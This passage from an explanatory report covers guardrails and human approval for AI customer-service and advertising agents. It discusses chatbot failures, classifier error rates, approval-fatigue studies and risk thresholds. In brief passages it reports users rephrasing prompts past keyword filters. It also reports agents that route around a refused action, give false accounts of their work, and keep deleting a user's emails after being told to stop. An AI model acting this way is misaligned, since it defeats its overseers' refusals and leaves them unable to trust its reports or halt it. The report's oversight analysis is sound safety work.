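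A topic filter could have refused the poem, and a tone check could have caught the swearing even though the customer had asked for it. A company should also repeat its tests after any update like this one, whether it changes the model, the instructions or the software around them, because earlier good behaviour is weak evidence of how a new version will behave.

None of these checks would have helped the customer find his parcel. DPD had human operators, but Boyle (2024) reports in *DPD customer service chatbot swears and says company is 'worst delivery firm'* that the customer told Sky News the bot couldn't pass him to one or give him any information about the parcel. If the bot had politely refused to write poetry, DPD would have avoided the viral post, but the customer would still have had no help. Transferring him to a human after two or three failed answers would have dealt with the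 cause of his frustration.

In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained that its telephone assistant, Olive, talked about its mother. One customer gave a date of birth, and Olive replied that its mother was born in the same year. Woolworths said that an employee had written the birthday responses several years earlier to make Olive more personal, so a language model had apparently not invented them. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) reports that the company removed the responses after the complaints.

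An analysis published by the University of Sydney (2026) suggests that something that looked like a birth date probably triggered a "fun fact" in an old decision tree, a set of fixed questions and prepared answers. This would explain Olive's remarks about birthdays, but it is less clear whether it explains another customer's report that Olive kept claiming to be a real person.

A check attached only to the language model would not have examined these lines, because the model didn't write them. The retailer should run its final checks just before a reply is sent, so that they cover model output, old scripts and standard templates. It should also have someone read all the existing scripts before connecting them to a new agent. This is much easier than predicting what a model might write, because the scripts contain a finite set of sentences.

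OverSixty reports that Olive also sometimes gave prices that differed from those on the Woolworths website, even for common groceries, and that the company was looking into it. According to the University of Sydney analysis, a language model needs a connection to a live database to give current prices, and a weak connection can produce outdated ones. Woolworths had not confirmed the cause.

If a poor connection was to blame, tone and topic checks would have made no difference. A source check might not have helped either, because it would approve a wrong price if it relied on the same outdated copy as the agent. It is safer for ordinary software to take the price from the system that charges customers at the checkout and insert it into the reply. If that system is unavailable, the agent should say it can't confirm the price.

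Woolworths warned customers on Olive's page that the assistant might make mistakes and that they should check the product label. The warning is honest, but it leaves the checking to customers. It also fits badly with the company's promotion of Olive as a convenient source of information, a point made in the full version of the analysis, which Mint published.

The same article cites research in which people responded well to chatbots with a name and a warm manner, but were more dissatisfied when such a chatbot failed than when a plainly mechanical one did. The retailer's tone rules could allow friendliness but forbid invented relatives, memories and typing sounds.

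### Viral stories about free coding help

In spring 2026, posts spread online claiming that Chipotle's and McDonald's customer service bots would write computer code for anyone who asked. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal McDonald's investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fake. Chipotle's spokeswoman told CIO that the post about its bot, Pepper, was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code.

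Chipotle's denial is disputed. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers did get Pepper to answer coding questions. One of them worked out how the chat service communicated with its servers, another connected it to a programming tool, and Chipotle then changed its product to stop this. Chipotle didn't answer CIO's follow-up questions about what Pepper runs on. The McDonald's denial relies on one unnamed source. Neither story is good evidence of how often chatbots leave their role, and a retailer shouldn't choose its controls based on a screenshot.

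Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, is a better-documented case. CIO describes users who got it to write a short program and give a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. According to Fast Company, it once refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but then listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals. Reddit users claimed that Amazon relied on a simple keyword filter, which they got around by rephrasing. If they were right, Rufus had the same weakness as Uber's blocklist, which missed most out-of-scope requests in testing.

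Off-topic use also costs money, since the company pays for the computing behind every answer. The retailer can limit this cost with a fixed cap on the number and length of messages in each conversation. The cap would work even when someone phrases a request in a way that gets past the topic filter, but it should allow for customers with complicated complaints.

### Where an advertisement appears

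When the retailer advertises its kettles, the older meaning of brand safety applies. An advertiser can check the whole site, also called a property or domain, or the individual item beside the advertisement, such as a video or post. Site checks are cheap and work reasonably well for a cookery magazine with one editor, but they are of little use on YouTube, which hosts both recipes and war footage.

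An advertiser might use a keyword list to block any page containing "shooting", which also excludes articles about basketball and photography. In Digiday's *‘Brand safety is moving from fear to curiosity’*, Richard Raddon, co-chief executive of the verification company Zefr, said that some agencies still upload such lists for the open web. He sells an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in saying this.

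In January 2026 Zefr received accreditation for item-level labelling from the Media Rating Council, an American body that audits advertising measurement. Zefr says it was the first independent company to receive it for YouTube. The accreditation letter from the council's chief executive (Ivie, 2026) limits the scope to English-language videos and music videos of YouTube's "in-stream" type and excludes Shorts, the platform's short videos. The accreditation indicates that Zefr's reported statistics comply with industry standards and with the procedures Zefr described, but it does not include an error rate for the labels.

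Google says its accreditation for YouTube covers an "advertiser safety error rate", so a large advertiser can reasonably ask Google what that rate is and how it is calculated.

Levi and colleagues at Zefr have published a more detailed test. Professional reviewers labelled 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. The researchers then gave six AI models the titles, pictures or video, and transcripts, and asked them yes-or-no questions such as whether a video featured alcohol. The results for death, injury and conflict varied most. The false-alarm rates here are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision figures, the share of a checker's alarms that were correct.

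| Checker | Risky videos missed | Suitable videos flagged | Cost for all 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | about 5% | $419 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | about 19% | $56 |
| Human reviewers | 4% | about 2% | $974 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash missed only slightly more of the risky videos than the human reviewers did and cost about 4 cents a video instead of 65, but it flagged far more suitable videos. GPT-4o had the opposite tradeoff, missing more risky videos but flagging fewer suitable ones. Levi and colleagues suggest using AI as a first filter, followed by human review. With a model like Gemini 2.0 Flash, reviewers could clear suitable videos that had been flagged, but they would not find the risky ones the model had passed.

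More than half the test videos in this category were risky, a much higher share than an ordinary advertiser should expect. If 1,000 of 100,000 videos were unsuitable, Gemini 2.0 Flash would, at the same error rates, miss 50 of them and reject almost 19,000 suitable ones. The retailer would lose a large part of its potential audience, and the affected websites and creators would lose income.

Some errors came from single words. Two models classed a video titled "grass dealer", about a lawn care company, as drug content. All six did the same with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction, and the models generally did worse in languages other than English. An accreditation limited to English does not cover those languages, and only about a third of the test videos were in English.

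The models in this test are now old, and newer ones may do better. The test also covered only the first minute of each video. A senior colleague measured human accuracy by checking a sample of the reviewers' work, which may favour the people over the models. Even so, an advertiser can learn more from these figures than from a summary score. Raddon himself said that a claim such as "99.9% brand safe" doesn't help a marketer much. On ten million views, it would still leave 10,000 advertisements beside unsuitable content, and the marketer couldn't tell from the score alone how objectionable that content was.

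### Agents that buy and write advertising

Advertising agents also decide where to spend, how much to bid and what to write. Meta is testing an assistant that plans campaigns and manages their budgets, Financial Express reports, and Walmart already uses one called Marty. Most of the evidence on how companies control these agents comes from practitioners' statements at conferences and in interviews. The practitioners describe what their companies do or recommend, but they don't give error rates or compare results with and without the controls.

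Spending is the most obvious worry. In Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*, Henry Webster of the advertising agency Kelly Scott Madison mentions the fear that an agent might spend a quarter's budget in a weekend. An agent might also get the price per thousand views wrong.

The retailer could set both a rolling daily spending limit of £1,000 and a maximum price of £8 per thousand views. If the agent misplaced a decimal point and bid £60 instead of £6, the daily limit alone would keep the loss to £1,000, but the money would buy a tenth of the expected audience. The maximum price would block the first such bid.

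Glenniss Richards, who runs digital media buying at the pharmaceutical company Bayer, said its spending caps stop bots from relying too heavily on established data partners, which would leave less room to test new ones. An agent that learns from past results will tend to favour the partners with the longest record, so a cap on each partner's share may correct a bias that an overall budget wouldn't. Richards did not say how large the caps are. Bayer also removes identifying details from data before using it in a campaign.

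Kelly Scott Madison has an agent called "the librarian", which acts as a gatekeeper for each client's brand voice. Other agents can consult it for the client's abbreviations and campaign names. Like the retrieval step in a customer conversation, it gives the writing agent correct material before it starts writing. Digiday doesn't describe the librarian as approving finished text, so an agent that didn't consult it, or ignored its answer, could still produce an advertisement in the wrong voice unless another check examined the result.

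Finished advertisements need the same checks for promises and forbidden claims as customer replies, and an error in one does more harm because thousands of people may see it. If an agent writes "free returns for life", the retailer has made an offer to everyone who reads it. Human review before release is much more practical for advertisements than for chats, because an advertisement can usually wait an hour for approval and a customer in a chat can't.

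Advertising executives disagree about how much of AI's work a person should approve. In Financial Express, Rohit Ohri, founder of Ohriginal, says every AI-led campaign should have a named person responsible for its claims, permissions and final execution, and someone with the power to stop it before release. Dhruv Sachdeva, founder of Humour Me, argues that people needn't approve every automated decision as long as they define the outcomes the machines pursue. Both can be right about different decisions, since nobody could review each of the thousands of bids an agent may make in a day, but a campaign has relatively few texts and images.

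Setting the outcome and leaving the agent to pursue it is also risky. An anonymous attendee at the conference where Webster and Richards spoke said that a model will reinterpret its user's intent over time and start to break out of its guardrails. This is one person's opinion, but it is a reason to enforce the budget and price limits in software that the agent can't change.

The advertising industry has begun work on common rules. In late April 2026 the IAB Tech Lab, which develops technical standards for digital advertising, launched a Programmatic Governance Council to outline workflows, a governance framework and guidance on making advertising auctions more transparent. Its first participants include WPP, Disney, Magnite, Yahoo, Amazon Ads and The Trade Desk. Several of them sell advertising space or run the systems that trade it, so an advertiser should still ask each supplier for its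 own miss and false-alarm rates and the sample used to measure them.

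## Designing human approval that catches mistakes

Under the retailer's table of rules, an employee must approve larger refunds, emails to unfamiliar addresses, public replies and changes of delivery address. These "ask" rules protect the company only if the employee notices when a request is wrong. Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people refuse such requests, and in both, people approved many of the requests they should have refused.

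### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran the larger experiment before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and approved or refused commands. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

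Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The supervising model behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 that the model let through.

Detection was also worse later in a session. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, though the early and late figures come from different testers. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the command before they'd had much time to get tired, so more breaks for reviewers would not have prevented those early approvals.

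Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify a change to it. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and the study covered one kind of work. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got past 50 prompts or how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous one, so the decline could partly reflect differences between people with long sessions and people with short ones. It also gives no false-alarm rate for this test. A check that refused every command would have scored 100%, so the result doesn't show how much legitimate work the people or the model would have blocked.

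Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and "serious" meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The result is in the same direction as the experiment's, but the true gap could well be smaller or larger.

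Programmers outside Anthropic describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their good habits in surveys like this one, so the real share of careful readers is probably lower.

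### Seven extra actions in a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry, a group closer to a retailer's support staff. Each participant supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

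Yan compared three ways of giving permission. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions by itself and passed the other ten to the participant. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The retailer's table uses the same three options.

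Writing rules in advance gave the weakest protection. People who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while those who wrote rules blocked about 40%. The adjusted gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule-writers also blocked less than the group with the AI model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

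The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to the participant. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Under these rules, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. The table shows how often participants approved the requests they received.

| Action outside the task | Approved by people who saw every action | Approved by rule-writers, when asked |
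|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

The airport call, which many people would welcome, raises the averages. With that call excluded, people who saw every action still approved 32% of the overreach.

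It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so much. The most cautious of them had chosen "never" for some categories and so didn't see those requests, which would leave a more permissive group answering the rest. But that can't explain the weaker protection overall, because the 40% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who have written rules feel they have already been careful. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, so a company can't judge its approval process by asking staff whether they feel in control.

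In the group with the AI model, the model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Even when a supervising model picks out the right cases, the company can lose the benefit if the person who receives them tends to approve them.

Nobody in the experiment risked real money or data, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Among the 94 randomly assigned participants, the gap was 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

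For the retailer, "ask" is less cautious than it looks. Four of the eleven rows in its table are set to "ask" outright, and each could be narrower. Changes of delivery address could go through automatically if the new address is already on the customer's account, and the rule could become "never" once the parcel has left the warehouse. Staff would then receive fewer requests. "Never" has a drawback too, since the participants' "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

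### Why the two results differ

Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the people in Yan's experiment who saw every action stopped about 60% of the overreach. Fatigue explains little of the gap, because even early in a session the testers stopped only about 17%.

The frequency of bad requests probably explains more. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones. In Yan's simulated day, seven of the 18 actions were overreach, and someone who has just refused two requests has a reason to read the next one. Bad requests will be rare at the retailer, so its staff will be in much the same position as Anthropic's testers.

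The prompts were also worded differently. Testers had to work out what a computer command would do, while Yan's participants read a plain sentence that gave the amount, the recipient or the data involved. Most people have an opinion about a decision like buying a $25 lounge pass. The prompts also interrupted the testers during a programming task. Yan's participants only had to decide, and they had just answered eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do without asking.

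The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, either, because Yan's 60% partly reflects people's preferences. Hardly anyone would knowingly approve a clearly dangerous command, but a participant who allowed the airport call may have seen that it was outside the task and liked the idea anyway. One who refused the lounge pass may have thought it poor value.

### What an approval request should show

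Neither experiment separates these causes. Hossain and colleagues isolated one by keeping the requests the same and changing what appeared on the screen. Each of 80 volunteers saw 12 requests on one of four screens. Half the requests were harmful, including the invoice case, in which an ordinary-looking file contains data the user had said not to send.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
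|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came simply from giving reviewers the facts. The last screen put the user's instruction at the top and, without adding new facts, combined the relevant events into a statement of what the action would do. In this case, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen's advantage over the full log is uncertain, because the interval around the adjusted difference of 7.9 points includes zero. The statement also didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps.

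When half the requests were harmful, reviewers who saw only a short description still approved 55% of the harmful ones. A company that gives reviewers too little information can expect poor results even from attentive people.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found the same problem when they studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, including damage, leaks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to approving everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide (some reports involved both). In one example, a user asked an agent to replace a word in a file, and the approval prompt showed a dense script that checked for the file, made the change and searched the result. A short command like "python3 setup.py"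 can be just as hard to judge, because it looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

People are more likely to post about a disaster than a near miss, so these reports can't show how often approval fails, but they do show how much damage a bad approval can do. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files or data, 40% involved a permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

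Suppose the retailer's agent wants to refund a £180 coffee machine. The raw tool call might read:

```
refund(order_id="88213", amount=180.00, reason="DAMAGED")
```

An employee who sees only this line will probably approve it, since customers do receive broken coffee machines. A better request would look like this:

```
Pay £180 to the card used for order 88213
Customer's request: refund for a coffee machine that arrived broken
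Policy: a refund or a replacement, within 28 days of delivery
Delivered: 12 days ago
Earlier steps: replacement machine sent 4 days ago
If approved: the customer keeps the replacement and gets the full price back
To undo: the customer or the bank must return the money
```

The fifth line changes the decision, and it comes from the warehouse system rather than the refund request. Ordinary software should fill in these lines from the company's records, because an agent's own account of its work is a poor source. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

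Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't. One of their interviewees, who is wary of letting agents delete anything, keeps backups to reverse mistakes. The approval request should also link to the evidence behind each line, because a confident but mistaken summary could mislead a reviewer who can't check it. Hossain and colleagues didn't show reviewers a verdict, so reviewers still had to compare the action with the instruction.

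Approval should apply only to the exact call on the screen. If the agent changes the amount or the card afterwards, the software should require a new approval.

The refusal button also needs some thought, because an agent may work around a refusal. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from a programming agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. At the retailer, an agent that can't pay the £180 refund might offer a £180 voucher instead. Staff could have one button that refuses only this refund and another that rules out any further compensation on the order, and the proxy would enforce their choice.

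Better requests take longer to read. At a median of 33 seconds each, reviewing 200 requests a day takes about 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 54 minutes for the short description. The retailer can spare that time only if it keeps the number of requests down.

### Reviewing plans and finished work

One way to help human reviewers catch mistakes is to have them review larger pieces of work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to run individual commands but 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of permission prompts, slightly below the current 97%.

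The gap between the two rejection rates suggests that people engage with plans. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives before the agent has done any work, and is the only one the user has to review. However, the rates don't measure how well people catch danger, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another design.

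A single support conversation rarely needs a plan, but a product recall does. If the retailer has sold 1,200 faulty kettles at £34 each, its agent might have to send 1,200 emails and make 1,200 refunds. Nobody would read 2,400 approval requests carefully. A manager could instead review one plan with the list of orders, the email text and the total cost of £40,800.

The plan restrains the agent only if software enforces what the manager approved. The proxy should load the list of orders and a temporary £40,800 limit, then refuse any refund to a customer who isn't on the list. A second checkpoint after the first 20 customers would catch a badly worded email before the other 1,180 received it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

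Users can review some work once, after the agent finishes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts or discards them. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo its own mistakes. Only reads of sensitive files, such as passwords, need an immediate decision, because nobody can undo a leak. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded about 99% of the time, as often as they did without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

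The retailer could handle product descriptions this way, letting the agent rewrite 300 of them overnight and showing an editor the changes in the morning. It can't stage a refund that a customer is waiting for. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. The retailer could also hold outgoing emails for a few minutes, but this only helps if someone is watching.

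### Who should approve

Reviewers can approve even a clear request without checking it properly if they have a reason to say yes. One of Salerno's interviewees described having three hours to deliver work and not reading anything the agent produced. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. For these people, refusing meant more work and a delay.

The retailer creates the same pressure if it judges support staff by the number of cases they close. An employee with a target of 60 cases a day loses time on every refusal, and the customer may also complain. Requests for larger refunds should go to someone whose targets don't depend on closing cases. That person needs to know the returns policy well enough to spot an exception, and needs the power to refuse without a manager's consent, ask the customer for more information and pause the agent.

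The evidence for this is indirect because none of these experiments varied the reviewer's authority or incentives. Independence alone is not enough, since Yan's participants had nothing to gain from the simulated trip and still approved 40% of the overreach when they saw every action.

Yan proposes that software could notice repeated approvals, such as those for messages to the same recipient, and suggest a narrower "allow" rule. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a considered choice. A company can accommodate both points if the software only suggests the rule and the rule's owner examines a sample of the earlier cases before accepting it. Without that review, a tired employee's approvals could become company policy.

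Human approval is still useful for rare and serious decisions. Anthropic's figures favour auto mode, but the company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on.

### From approving to interrupting

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving each step. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

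Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step, which leaves new users little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The study also found that uninterrupted work in the longest-running sessions nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. In Salerno's survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, and 52% said they check the result at the end.

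The figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes, because an interruption may correct a dangerous action or just add a detail that the user forgot. People who have completed 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may give it different tasks. On complex tasks, the agent itself pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

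In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) also look beyond approval and organise oversight around auditing after the event, real-time monitoring and steering. Monitoring and steering suit a programmer who is watching one agent and knows what it should be doing. The retailer's agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, far too many for one employee to follow. The retailer's staff need alerts that point them to particular conversations, such as those with a third refund request on one order or a customer who has asked twice for a person. They also need irreversible actions to wait long enough for someone to respond.

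An interruption must also take effect at once. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Both instructions worked only if the model followed them. The retailer's stop button should instead cut off the agent's access at the proxy, so that the next tool call fails whatever the model does.

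## Deciding how much to send to reviewers

Reviewers take less care as requests pile up, so each request uses attention that a later, more dangerous one may need. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that, beyond a certain point, sending reviewers more actions makes a system less safe.

Even careful reviewers don't check everything closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Most respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but many found supervising them mentally demanding. The sample wasn't representative, and the answers were self-reported.

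### Scores, thresholds and unequal costs

The retailer's rules send every refund over £50 and up to £500 to staff. A risk score can sort those refunds more finely. In Turan's system, fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model gives the rest a number from 0 to 100. Any action that scores at or above a threshold goes to a person. At the retailer, a £60 refund for a kettle already back at the warehouse might score 10, while a £60 refund to a new card, the third on the same account this month, might score 70.

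To set the threshold, Turan assigns a cost to each kind of error, where 1 is the nuisance of one needless interruption:

| What the action deserved | Cost if it runs automatically | Cost if it goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| To run (safe) | 0 | 1 |
| A person's approval | 5 | 0 |
| To be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Suppose an action is either safe or should be blocked, and the probability that it should be blocked is p. Letting it run has an expected loss of 50p, and sending it to a person has a loss of 1 either way, so review is better whenever p is above 2%. If the action is instead either safe or in need of approval, and p is the probability that it needs approval, the expected loss is 5p for running it and 1 − p for reviewing it. Review is then better only when p is above one in six.

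When errors are weighted this unequally, a weak score sends many actions to review. Turan tested his system on 125 actions by programming agents, and the best policy under this weighting was to escalate almost everything. The score could avoid every miss only with a false-alarm rate of about 100%. With a stronger model, a small share of actions could safely skip review. Turan chose the figure of 50 himself, and a lower one would move the threshold.

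The cost table also assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. To account for errors that reviewers miss, a company can multiply the chance that the action is wrong by the loss if it is and by the chance that the reviewer would notice. Review is worthwhile if the result exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time and the customer's wait.

If a £65 refund has a 1% chance of being wrong and a reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, review saves about 33p on average, but two minutes of an employee's time at £18 an hour costs 60p. If an email has a one in 1,000 chance of disclosing someone's medical history and the loss would be £10,000, the same two minutes save £5 on average.

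### When more review catches less

Turan's simulation lets the reviewer's reliability fall as the work accumulates:

```
r(l) = max(r_min, 1 - 0.02 × max(0, l - C))
```

Here r is the reviewer's reliability, the chance that he or she catches a dangerous action, l is the number of reviews so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews possible before tiring. The lowest possible reliability, r_min, is 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, reaching 0.5 at the 50th and its floor of 0.2 at the 65th.

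Turan then varied the share of the 125 actions sent to this reviewer and counted the dangerous ones that got through, either because the score missed them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

| Capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
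| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating 64% of the 125 actions means 80 reviews, with an average reliability of about 65% according to the formula. Escalating all 125 lowers the average to about 48%. The extra 45 actions now have some chance of being caught, but every dangerous action among the original 80 has a lower one. If the score ranks actions reasonably well, most of the dangerous actions were already in the 80, so the loss outweighs the gain. Escalating less than 64% is also worse, because more dangerous actions would skip review than a less tired reviewer could make up for.

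The curve turns because Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way. If reliability never fell, escalating everything would always be safest. He describes this as a modelling result and proposes a follow-up study of real reviewers. Anthropic's testers did catch fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but they started at about 17%, far below the 100% in the formula. The formula also has no term for rest, so a reviewer whose reliability has reached the floor never recovers.

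The actions in the simulation are another limitation. Turan chose them to be hard, including 54 ambiguous ones and 23 that were disguised or adversarial, and labelled them all himself. By his labels, 83 of the 125 needed approval or blocking, whereas perhaps one in 100 of the retailer's actions is harmful. The simulation gives the retailer good reason to look for a point where extra review stops helping, but it doesn't show that 64% is the right share to escalate.

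### Disagreement about what is risky

Setting a threshold also requires some agreement about which actions are dangerous. Turan had three AI personas (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance) label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic persona labeled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45.

Their overall agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For example, if reviewers would agree 40% of the time by chance but actually agreed 71% of the time, they would have covered 31 of the 60 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.52.

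AI personas are a poor substitute for staff, but people disagree with one another to a similar degree. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer-science students whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse in each of 156 situations. All three agreed in only 79. On the simpler question of whether the agent should act at all, their agreement was 0.543 on a similar scale.

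People seem to agree more about whether an action is safe than about whether it needs permission. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators judged the safety of 84 agent actions and were unanimous on 70. But the benchmark's designers removed some scenarios in which the user's request was unclear, and people are most likely to disagree about those.

The retailer can find out where employees disagree by having three experienced ones separately label the same 100 past requests. One may always approve a refund requested two days after the deadline, for example, while another never does. Where they disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and the manager responsible for it should settle the question in writing. Lowering the review threshold would only send more of these cases to people who will decide them differently.

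Written rules also help the scoring model. Pochampally tested three AI models on cases that an explicit policy settled. Their accuracy was at least 97.3%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they shouldn't. Without such rules, ten models matched the students' majority answer in 51% to 73% of situations.

The facts of some disputes also become clear over time. Turan limits his argument to judgements without an objective answer and excludes bank fraud, where the truth usually becomes known. The retailer may learn weeks later that a "broken" kettle is for sale online, so for refunds it can check both the score and its staff's decisions against what happened.

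Agreement with staff isn't enough to show that a score works. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that matched the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But its answer changed in only nine of 48 pairs of situations that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action. In all 12 pairs that tested higher stakes, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed with the students most often, acted just as readily when the stakes rose. Some of the pairs differed in other ways too, so these results are rough. The retailer can run the same kind of check by scoring one refund request at £60 and again at £400.

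The proxy should apply the threshold, rather than leaving the agent to decide when to ask for approval. All ten models stopped to ask the user less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

### Working out the staff hours

The retailer needs to know how many requests there are per day, how long a proper review takes, and how many staff hours are available. It can count the requests by running its rules in shadow mode for a week. To estimate the review time, it should time a few dozen reviews by someone who isn't in a hurry and who opens the evidence behind each request. The 33 seconds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment is probably too short, since the volunteers had everything on one screen.

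Suppose two employees can each spend four hours a day on reviews, a total of 480 minutes. The figures below are invented for the example.

| Request | Requests a day | Minutes each | Total minutes | Requests after changes | Minutes after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund over £50 | 160 | 2 | 320 | 70 | 140 |
| New delivery address | 150 | 1 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Email to an address not on the order | 60 | 2 | 120 | 60 | 120 |
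| Reply on a public review site | 30 | 4 | 120 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 400 | | 710 | 190 | 350 |

Under the original rules, the work takes 710 minutes, so nearly four hours of it would be left undone each day. In practice, the employees would probably finish by reading less. A policy as strict as Waghmare and Sufi's would produce more than 3,100 requests a day, which would take over 100 hours to review at two minutes each.

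Filling all 480 minutes would be a mistake too, because requests arrive unevenly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to work that AI drafts and people check:

```
average wait = u / (1 - u) × (1 + v²) / 2 × average review time
```

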